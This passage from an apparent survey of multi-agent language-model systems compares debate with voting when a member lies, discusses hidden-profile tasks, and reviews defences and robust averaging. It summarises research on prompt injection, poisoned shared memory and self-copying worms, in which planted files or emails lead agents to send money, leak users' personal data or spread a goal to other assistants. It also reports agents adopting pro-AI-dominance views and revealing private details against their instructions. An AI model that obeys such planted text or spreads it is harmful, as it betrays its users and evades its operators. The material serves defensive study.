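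The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The first is that agents update only by counting, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. The second is that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This is true at the start when identical agents all read each other.

A liar breaks the second assumption because it never gives the right answer and never updates. If it replaces one of the five agents above, the honest ones read 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 right answers on average in the first round. Their expected belief falls to 5.4 / 10 = 0.54, then to 0.50 and 0.48 in the next two rounds. The decline slows because each round is a smaller share of the growing total, but it never reverses. A persuasive liar breaks the first assumption too. If its message counts as much as three ordinary ones, the expected belief falls to 5.4 / 12 = 0.45 in one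 round.

The counting assumption also leaves out what debate is supposed to contribute, which several papers include. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift upwards if agents state their confidence and it tends to be higher when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same drift by training agents to form their own critique of what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites, alongside the martingale result, a theory by Hu and colleagues that derives conditions under which debate beats the first vote. A liar can easily fake confidence, but it can only try to mislead agents that form their own critiques.

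It is hard to say how much room there is for improvement. Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires knowing the correct answers in advance. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. Part of that gain is luck, since the rule also keeps correct guesses, but agents were evidently abandoning many correct answers. Two practical versions that favoured the previous round's majority came close to the plain vote but didn't beat it on average.

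Becker and colleagues made the most direct comparison between debate and voting with a bad agent present, although their bad agent was misinformed, not lying. They gave the same false passages to the same number of agents in both conditions. With one misinformed agent in three, debate was never significantly better than a vote among agents who had not spoken to each other, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse with all three models. An honest agent that disagreed with the misinformed one was also more likely to adopt its answer when speaking last (24% to 62% of cases) than when speaking first (at most 17%).

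Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a vote before discussion would have prevented harm. A user asked five agents to update an address, and a planted instruction led them to a file containing instructions to pay a bill. Before the discussion, two of the five recommended paying, too few to win a vote. After one round of discussion, all five recommended it, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent given the same task read the file and did not pay.

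When misinformed agents made up two or all three of the group, and so held the majority, debate beat voting by up to 24 points in Becker and colleagues' tests. Llama-3.3-70B benefited on fewer tasks than the other two models. Each debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, while a vote used fewer than 5,000.

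## Credulity and suspicion among agents

Honest agents in a debate are often credulous, adopting the answer of a colleague who is lying or misinformed. Making agents harder to persuade would limit this, but it can also make them so suspicious that they dismiss a colleague who is right. Discussion helps only when an agent that is wrong gives way to one that is right. Excessive suspicion does most harm when the dismissed colleague knows something that nobody else in the group knows.

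### Why a general warning trades one error for the other

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, describes the trade-off with two numbers. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well an agent tells correct challenges from wrong ones. Bias, c, measures how much conviction the agent needs before it gives way. If H is the share of correct challenges the agent accepts and F is the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

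d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

An agent with d′ = 1.5 and c = 0 accepts 77% of correct challenges and 23% of wrong ones. An instruction to be more sceptical might raise c to 0.8 and leave d′ unchanged. The agent would then accept only 6% of wrong challenges, but also only 48% of correct ones. It would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 64% of the challenges it received were wrong, and an operator rarely knows that share in advance.

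*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with simulated users instead of peer agents. The users disputed the models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. One prompt told the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up when they re-examined it. When users claimed authority, the prompt cut the share of wrong challenges that Llama 3.3 70B accepted from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the share of correct ones from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna likewise accepted fewer challenges of both kinds and became no better at telling them apart. The prompt hardly affected Ministral 3B, a small model.

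Warning a group about possible traitors carries a similar risk, since honest members may start to doubt each other.

### Four scouts, one of them lying

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, includes a test related to each error. In the credulity test, a Claude model makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot observe. The model depends on reports from four scripted scouts, each of whom sees part of the truth. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the model that a scout might be unreliable.

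The listener can still catch the liar because the reports overlap. If one scout calls a road fast and another calls it slow, the listener knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also calls it slow, the listener has reason to suspect the first. The "learn who lies" baseline drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted them. The "trust everyone" baseline averages all the reports, even when they conflict.

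As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between the two baselines, and the ordering held in four scenarios. Recent models can evidently detect an unreliable source without being warned. But the scouts never argue back, so the test provides little evidence about how well models resist persuasion.

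The better baseline works because only one scout lies. If two scouts made the same honest mistake, a listener that believed any two who agreed over the third would reject the correct report.

### The hidden profile

The other test uses the hidden profile, a design that the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, and facts that individual members hold privately favour the right one. The members do not know that their information differs.

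Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to shelter. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels; that East Town, beyond a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers; and that the school on North Hill lacks privacy. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and count against the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

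In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes with Mythos 5 groups, but in only 17% to 36% with groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ties may account for part of this shortfall, because a majority required three of the four votes.

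Anthropic presents the two tests as near-opposites. The scout test penalises a listener for relying on a bad source, while the hidden profile test rewards a group for giving one dissenter more weight than an apparent consensus. A single level of trust therefore cannot work for both tests.

The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that the experiments covered only Claude models and that Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much the results depend on the particular scenarios.

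### Silence or disbelief?

A group can fail a hidden-profile task because its members dismiss a colleague's private fact or because nobody mentions it. Li and colleagues separated these causes with HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents mostly believed the private facts once they heard them, so the groups had failed mainly because members didn't share what they knew.

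Asking agents to disclose information worked less well than forcing them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups whose prompts told them to share all their information scored only 47%, compared with 73% for agents that had all the facts from the start. Human groups had the same difficulty, scoring 38.5% on these tasks after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals with all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many earlier studies in which human groups spent much more time discussing facts that all members knew than facts only one member knew.

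Disbelief also occurs. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) isolated it by giving a model written notes containing every fact, each labelled with the agents who had stated it. When the useful facts came from one agent each and the misleading ones from all four, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 97.2% without the labels. Four names beside a fact were no better evidence than one, because the researchers had given the shared facts to all four agents.

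How much weight a majority deserves depends on whether its members reached their answers independently. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each right 70% of the time and independently of the others. When one agent disagrees with the other two, it is right 30% of the time. If one of those two copied the other, the dissenter is right 50% of the time. A listener that treats all answers as independent will be too suspicious of lone dissenters in any group whose members share a source or repeat each other.

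Imel and colleagues also criticise the hidden-profile design because its rare facts are always the helpful ones. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 91% of the time from notes that held only the private facts, 6% from notes with only the shared facts, and 35% with no notes. A model could therefore score well by always believing whatever the fewest agents know. Their benchmark, CrossProfile, keeps the facts' wording the same but changes which agents hold them. When space in the notes was limited, prioritising the rarest facts led to 90–97% accuracy if the private facts were useful and the shared facts misled. When the roles were reversed, accuracy was 18–40%. On average, the rule did no better than keeping facts at random.

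The same objection applies to Anthropic's hidden-profile test. Mythos 5's 85% could reflect good judgement about evidence from a single agent or a general preference for such evidence. The scout result makes a general preference less likely, because the lone dissenting report in that test was often a lie.

### Agreeable agents

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, encourages credulity and can suppress useful dissent. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) used prompts to vary debaters' sycophancy across eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. The debaters ran on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

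Groups in which everyone was highly agreeable usually did worst, and many of the best groups mixed highly agreeable agents with less agreeable ones. The effects were modest, with a gap of at most 5.9 percentage points between the best and worst combinations. Two Qwen debaters scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on everyday-reasoning questions whatever their prompts. Changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference. Agents with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But the model that assigned the scores checked whether agents changed their answers to match others, so part of this correlation comes from how sycophancy was scored.

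In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) varied the models, the task and the number of debate rounds, but not the agents' temperament. Each group had three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and no group included a lying agent. On everyday-reasoning questions, all ten combinations scored 0.8 to 8.0 points lower after debate than in a vote on their first answers. On school arithmetic, six of the ten improved.

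An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. A lone agent that is right may therefore give in before it has a chance to persuade the others. But giving in is often sensible for a lone agent, as the calculation above illustrates, so fewer switches by lone agents would not necessarily mean better judgement.

Li and colleagues tried the opposite remedy and told some members of four-agent HiddenBench groups to dissent. The table shows accuracy after discussion.

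| Model | No dissenters | One | Two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

One dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini's by almost two-thirds, and no single amount of dissent suited every model. Li and colleagues suggest that dissent disrupts groups that already share information well. However, Gemini's high starting score depends on the tasks, since its groups averaged 55.0% on the full benchmark.

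### Do courts, markets and reputation carry over?

People limit misplaced trust and misplaced doubt partly through institutions. In Anthropic's account, courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, markets combine what individuals privately know, and the risk of losing one's reputation discourages manipulation. These institutions don't make anyone a better judge of truth, but they change the incentives for communicating so that both errors are more likely to come to light. Language-model agents lack such institutions and usually have no reputation to lose.

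Incentives work only on someone who can lose something. An agent instructed to mislead gets its goal from its instructions, and its operator can replace it with a fresh copy once the others stop believing it. A penalty might still deter the operator, if somebody can trace the agent to its owner. Wynn and colleagues promised honest agents a payoff for each correct answer. The agents switched from right answers to wrong ones no less often, and in many cases more often. The payoff wasn't real, so the result is evidence against incentives that exist only in a prompt, but it doesn't show what training with real rewards could do.

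Reputation can also help listeners even when it does not deter the liar. Models can often judge a peer's reliability from its track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, though small models did so only 40–52.5% of the time on a harder set. However, agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) formed accurate views of each other over repeated negotiations but did not reach significantly better outcomes without guidance on using those views.

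Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, found the same gap in 324 scenarios in which a model had to decide when to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Claude Sonnet 5 generally adjusted to evidence about the partner, but it checked in 29 of 32 cases where checking cost more than it was worth. These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that models understand that sources have motives but tend not to act on this unprompted. The gap is not universal, since GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 97% of the scenarios. The scenarios stated the costs and the rules of the partner's behaviour, which real teams seldom know.

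Procedures carry over to agents better than incentives do. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then weigh the evidence before voting. This procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, even though the agents gained nothing by speaking up.

A check that the speaker cannot influence can reduce both credulity and excessive suspicion. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, a customer-service agent was allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of seven models never made the change without confirmation, whatever the user claimed, and made it for at least 98% of confirmed users. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up correct answers in 96% to 100% of challenges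 in the question-answering experiment. Most claims between agents come with no such confirmation, so a listener can only compare them with what other agents report.

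## Poisoned shared memory, scratchpads and blackboards

In most of the experiments described so far, a bad agent did harm by sending messages while the others worked. If the team keeps a shared memory, a bad agent can also leave a false record there that keeps misleading others after the agent has gone. Honest agents may merge the record into a summary that no longer shows where the claim came from. The record may also sit unused for weeks, because many systems retrieve a record only when its subject comes up.

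### Three kinds of store

A scratchpad holds working notes for the task in progress, such as intermediate results and the steps already taken. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes false entries that record a tool as having already succeeded at a job, which lead agents to choose that tool again. A false entry in a private scratchpad misleads one agent, while one in a shared scratchpad misleads every agent that later works from it. Agents can also share a scratchpad by accident, when two of them use the same name for their notes in a common store.

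Agents coordinate work through a blackboard by posting proposals, partial results and commitments there instead of writing to each other separately. The design goes back to HEARSAY-II, a speech-understanding system whose modules posted their hypotheses to a central store. A false post can change what agents do as well as what they believe. For example, if an agent claims a job it isn't doing, the others may skip that job.

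A retrieval database keeps records of many past tasks, of which an agent sees only a few at a time. As *SMSR* (2026) explains, the system represents the agent's query and each record as vectors, q and m, and gives the agent the k records with the highest cosine similarity,

similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖).

A poisoned record can therefore have great influence even if it is a tiny share of the database. Suppose a database of 10,000 records includes four on refunds, and an attacker adds a fifth. The false record is 0.01% of the database, but with k = 5 it is 20% of what an agent reads whenever a customer asks for a refund.

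Agents can also use other systems as shared memory. In 2026, OpenAI's research models left each other messages in a package manager, a store for software components.

### The life of a poisoned entry

A poisoned entry has to pass through several steps before it does harm, and each kind of defence acts at a particular step.

| Step | What happens | Defences that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An agent saves the false entry | Write permissions, screening of new entries |
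| Storage | The entry stays in the store | Expiry, rollback |
| Retrieval | A related query brings it into an agent's context | Consensus checks, limits on entry length |
| Use | The agent repeats it or acts on it | Blocking risky actions after the agent reads an untrusted entry |
| Rewriting | Honest agents copy it into new entries in their own words | Provenance labels that carry over to every copy |

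The agent that saves a poisoned entry is often honest. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) distinguishes a malicious agent that writes false information itself from an honest one that reads a hostile web page or document and saves what it found. Dash, Ge and colleagues, in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

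Storage can also make a false claim more credible. When an agent first reads a malicious email, a defence may treat the text as untrusted because it came from outside. After the agent saves the text, many systems insert it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that models trust most. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that the text then bypasses defences designed for tool outputs.

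Memory systems differ in how much they rewrite entries, and rewriting can either spread a poisoned entry or weaken it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) followed poisoned entries through five memory systems in 155 long tasks, each spanning several sessions. All five were vulnerable, but the effects on the agent's later behaviour varied substantially.

### Attacks on a single agent's memory

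Much of this research starts from two attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. In AgentPoison, the attacker writes directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA, the attacker only asks the agent questions, as any user might, and the agent saves the harmful records. Chu reports that MINJA got its records into memory 98.2% of the time, but an agent must still retrieve a record and rely on it before it does harm. MINJA exploits memory shared by many users, but those users may all be talking to one agent, so its success rate does not measure what happens in a team.

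Critics doubt that these attacks would work in practice. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that the attacker needs access to the memory store or to the agent itself, which would normally require the user's credentials. According to *MemPoison* (2026), earlier attacks also assume that the agent stores every input, and they fail when it saves selectively.

Das and colleagues tested an attacker with less access, who could only send emails. An email assistant read one malicious message and then completed up to 100 ordinary sessions before its user brought up a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The attack succeeded if the assistant then sent the attacker all the personal details the user had just given. A program refined the malicious emails by trial and error against each type of memory, and the researchers tested the best ones on new cases. The table shows success rates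 after 100 sessions, each based on 60 runs.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A list of facts that the assistant edits | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts from conversations | 80% | 85% |
| A retrieval database of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent conversations kept whole in the context | 100% | 60% |

The success rate did not decline steadily with more intervening sessions, so a dormant record can evidently last a long time and still take effect at the right moment.

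*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites this attack as proof that shared memory is dangerous. But the assistant worked alone, with a memory that served one user. In a team, the harm might be worse because more agents could retrieve the record, or it might be smaller because one of them could notice the record and warn the others. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

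### Groups that share a store

In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested groups of ten GPT-4.1-mini agents that scheduled meetings, each knowing only its own user's preferences. The agents negotiated on blackboards where they could add posts but not delete any. Teams normally scored 81.8 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible schedule) to 100 (the best).

With one malicious agent, the score was 81.7. When an outsider poisoned the communication once, twice or three times, it fell to 80.8, 80.6 and 79.1 respectively. Scores varied between runs by five to ten points, so even the largest drop could be due to chance. Nakamura and colleagues write that a single adversary is enough to misalign the whole system, but they concede that the loss was not significant. The agents may have been hard to mislead because each already had its own user's preferences and did not need to get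 them from the blackboard.

Other attacks on the same teams always worked. An agent that had learned someone's private details revealed them when another agent asked, although its instructions forbade this. An attacker could also post enough text to overflow the agents' contexts and cause an error, which happened in all 30 runs. The attacker used far fewer tokens than the team needed for its task. Measuring only the quality of the teams' schedules would not have revealed either problem.

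*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested how contamination spreads through a pipeline of four GPT-4o-mini agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. The experimenters contaminated only the planner. Without any defence, contamination reached the validator's final output in 75 of 100 runs. In 39 of those runs, all four agents showed contamination. In the other 36, at least one earlier agent's output looked clean, so checking that agent alone would have missed the contamination. The agents shared a registry but also exchanged messages and tool results, and the experiment does not separate these routes.

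### Instructions that copy themselves

A malicious entry can include an instruction to copy it into new messages or files, so it spreads without further help from the attacker. In 2024, Gu and colleagues simulated such an attack, called Agent Smith, among up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). All the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, which is now several generations old. The same year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that one compromised agent could pass malicious instructions to the rest of its team through ordinary messages.

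A simple model borrowed from epidemiology shows when such an instruction spreads. Suppose an infected agent meets c others a day, infects each uninfected one with probability p, and stays infected for D days on average before someone cleans its memory. While nearly everyone is still uninfected, it infects

R = c × p × D

others. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows at first and then slows as uninfected agents become scarce. With i for the infected share of the population, the daily change is

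di/dt = c p i (1 − i) − i / D,

which settles at i = 1 − 1/R. With two meetings a day, a 20% chance of infection and cleaning after five days, R is 2 and half the agents end up infected. Cleaning after two days lowers R to 0.8 and ends the outbreak.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule, without cleaning, that an idea tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/p others. The researchers tested teams of six coding agents that could share files and message each other. One agent in each team had instructions to spread an ideology, and a colleague counted as infected if its memory file clearly argued for that ideology at the end. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the view that AI should dominate humans, while those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it completely. Advocacy of AI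 welfare spread among agents running on every model except DeepSeek, whose agents did not record it in memory.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs, and a program wiped their contexts between sessions, so ideas could survive only in files. Some messages lasted for ten hops, but many changed. One message claimed at first that agents depended on American technology. It lost this political content but kept spreading as a remark about their dependence on Linux infrastructure.

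Adding a brief warning about such ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. Warnings had helped much less in Amayuelas and colleagues' debates. A likely reason is that an instruction to copy a text looks odd to an agent that is watching for it, while a false answer in a debate looks like any other answer.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested more recent models under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each assistant worked for one user and had a private memory. The assistants could not message each other, but their users exchanged files, and one file contained the attack. An assistant that read this file might save the attacker's goal to its memory and later write it into another document for another assistant to read. To keep the attack text from degrading at each hop, the attacker included an instruction to send documents through the attacker's online service,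 which restored a clean copy of the text.

The researchers ran each model twice in 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants. An assistant counted as infected if its memory held the attacker's goal.

| Model | Assistants infected | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Chance of each further hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
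| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for runs that ended while the attack was still spreading. By this estimate, the share of surviving chains halves about every two hops with GPT-5.6 Luna but barely falls with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, which is the R of the simple model. But infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, because most files that uninfected assistants read were clean. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69%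 of transmissions.

These results look much worse than those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, who call the threat real but currently limited. Part of the difference comes from the attacker's service, which prevented the drift that weakened many of the messages in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study. *Share-Borne* also optimised the attack separately for each model, and some of its goals were as harmless as a preference for Coca-Cola. The optimisation took more work on stronger models. GPT-5.6 Luna required 4,002 development jobs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571, when about a fifth of runs reached a second hop.

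An attack can persist even longer in a configuration file, because an agent loads the file every time it starts. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a widely used open-source framework for personal agents, on an isolated network. Across five models and 2,250 trials, the attack succeeded 63% of the time and spread up to five hops. The attack succeeded 82% of the time when it arrived in an add-on package that one agent recommended to another.

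Self-copying instructions can also arise without anyone intending to write them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an automated attacker at OpenAI produced them in simulated environments, where agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations.

### What the defences cost

Das and colleagues measured how well four defences protected their email assistant and how much ordinary work the defences prevented. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a retrieval database. The utility column shows average success across seven kinds of task, such as recalling a fact or answering an email.

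| Defence | Attack success | Utility | Does any kind of task fail completely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | No |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | No |
| Save nothing from sessions that read email | 5% | 71% | Yes |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No |
| Label entries by origin and restrict sending | 0% | 71% | Yes |

The first two defences are write permissions. Saving only the user's messages keeps the attacker's text out, but it cut the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions from 95% to 25%. The length limit has a smaller drawback but is weaker, because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. When the assistant kept a list of facts instead of a database, the limit did not reduce the attack's success.

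Provenance labels record where an entry came from. In Das and colleagues' strictest defence, anything the assistant saves after reading email carries an "untrusted" label, and any session that retrieves such an entry loses the ability to send email. The attack then fails whatever the model does, provided that every copy keeps its label. However, the assistant can no longer read a message and reply to it without the user's help. In a team, each agent that rewrites an entry would have to pass the label on. As agents built on one another's notes, more of the store would become untrusted, and more agents would lose permission to act.

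*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a less drastic separation. New entries go into an untrusted area, and the system admits them to trusted memory only in a fixed format that gives them little authority over the agent. This restricts free-form notes, which are often the reason for having a memory.

Screening can also catch suspicious entries before an agent saves them. A classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* looked for instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones. Those attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, so it might catch fewer infected memories from an attacker who knew about it. Restricting which outside servers an assistant may contact would block the attacker's copying service, and would barely limit an assistant that needs only a few servers.

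Consensus checks such as A-MemGuard compare related memories at retrieval and look for one that disagrees with the rest. *When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that this does not suit memories of plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare. Like Wolf and colleagues' filter for advisers' messages, the method also fails once false records outnumber honest ones. Removing duplicates helps only if the false records closely resemble each other. A consensus check could also discard a true fact that only one agent had observed, the kind of information that hidden-profile groups most need.

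Expiry deletes entries after a set time. It would have to happen fairly quickly to stop an attack like the one by Das and colleagues, which still worked after 100 sessions, and it would delete useful records just as quickly. Rollback restores the store to an earlier state. This requires knowing when the poisoning happened, and it loses every good entry made since. A false record also stays in the store after the agent that wrote it is removed.

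Jing and colleagues warn that rollback is much harder in a group than for a single agent. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, for example, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and they passed the attack on to others. Resetting one assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the next file it read could have reinfected it. Cleaning agents faster always lowers R in the simple growth model, but only because that model leaves out files. A real clean-up would have to find every document and memory derived from the original, which is possible only if the system recorded those links from the start.

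OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped Zhang and colleagues' attack completely. But none of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle of infection.

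## Voting and robust averaging

Finding a bad agent and undoing its damage is difficult, but a team may not have to identify the agent if the aggregation rule limits how much one member can change the result. Voting does this by counting each member once. Some ways of averaging scores also limit each member's influence, though the ordinary mean does so poorly.

### Breakdown points

Suppose five evaluators score an answer from 0 to 1. Three honest ones give it 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and two liars give it 0. The mean is 2.3 / 5 = 0.46, so a good answer looks mediocre. The median, the middle of the five scores in order, is 0.7. Whatever the two liars report, the median stays between 0.7 and 0.8, the lowest and highest honest scores.

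A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of inputs that someone must control to push the result anywhere. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) defines it by letting the bad inputs go to infinity. One such input can move a mean without limit, so the mean of n inputs has a breakdown point of 1/n. The median of five inputs has a breakdown point of 3/5. Some papers, including *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), instead give the largest share of bad inputs that a rule withstands, which is 2/5 for the same median.

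A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The table compares the three rules when a third liar, who also scores the answer 0, either joins the five evaluators or replaces the one who gave 0.7.

| Rule | Breakdown point for five scores | Two liars | Third liar joins | Third liar replaces an honest evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/5 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
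| Trimmed mean (drops one at each end) | 2/5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Median | 3/5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |

With six evaluators, the two middle scores are 0 and 0.7, so the median is by convention 0.35. With three liars out of five, the liars can set the median to any value. The median thus resists liars well up to its limit and then fails abruptly. On a fixed scale, the mean fails gradually, because each of n evaluators can move it by at most 1/n of the scale.

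A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a good result if honest evaluators disagree. If they score an answer 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, two liars can bring the median down to 0.2 or up to 0.9.

When evaluators score several criteria at once, a program can take the median of each criterion separately, but the result may match nobody's opinion. Suppose three evaluators each give full marks on a different one of three criteria and zero on the other two. The separate medians are all zero, although every evaluator found something to praise. The geometric median avoids this by treating each evaluator's scores as one point and finding the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

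z = argmin Σₖ ‖z − aₖ‖.

In this example it gives a third of full marks on every criterion. For a single criterion it is the ordinary median, and its breakdown point is also about one half.

Plurality voting has no single breakdown point, because the number of liars it withstands depends on how the honest votes are split. Two liars cannot outvote three honest agents who agree. But if ten honest agents cast four votes for the right answer and two for each of three wrong ones, three liars can win by backing one of the wrong answers, though they make up only 23% of the group.

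Extreme inputs also occur without an attacker. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) studied panels drawn from 13 open-weight judge models. The program recorded zeros on every criterion when a judge's output was unreadable, as were a third of the smallest judge's replies to one set of multilingual prompts. The geometric median did about 19% better than the mean when corrupted scores looked plausible on each criterion but not in combination. Its advantage was far larger when scores were well outside the scale, but a simple range check would also stop those. The mean remains the better choice when scores are imprecise but unbiased.

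### Why text is harder than numbers

A program cannot take the median of five essays directly. It must first match answers that mean the same thing, score them, or embed them as vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. A lying agent can attack any of these steps.

Matching answers to count votes is easy for multiple-choice questions. With open questions, honest agents may split their votes by wording the same conclusion differently, while colluding liars can use identical words.

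Scoring usually relies on a judge model, which may be influenced by how an answer is presented. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, had models choose between conflicting solutions to competition mathematics problems. They then showed each model its chosen answer once and the strongest rival answer twice. The models abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices, but also 19.1% of their right ones. Some would have switched if simply asked again, but repetition made switching more common, and a lying agent can easily repeat its answer. Rewriting all solutions in the same plain style improved or maintained the models' accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons.

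Embeddings reflect subject and wording as well as truth. A report that changes one dose, or leaves out one "not", may be closer to the honest reports than those reports are to each other. An honest report can also be far from the rest. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that a specialist may be an outlier because it saw evidence that the others did not. Discarding outliers can therefore discard that evidence, which is also a drawback of consensus checks on shared memory.

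### DecentLLMs: robust averaging of scores

In some protocols for groups with Byzantine members, one leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A malicious leader can waste a round, and a mediocre proposal can pass even when another agent has a better answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, which is designed to work without a leader.

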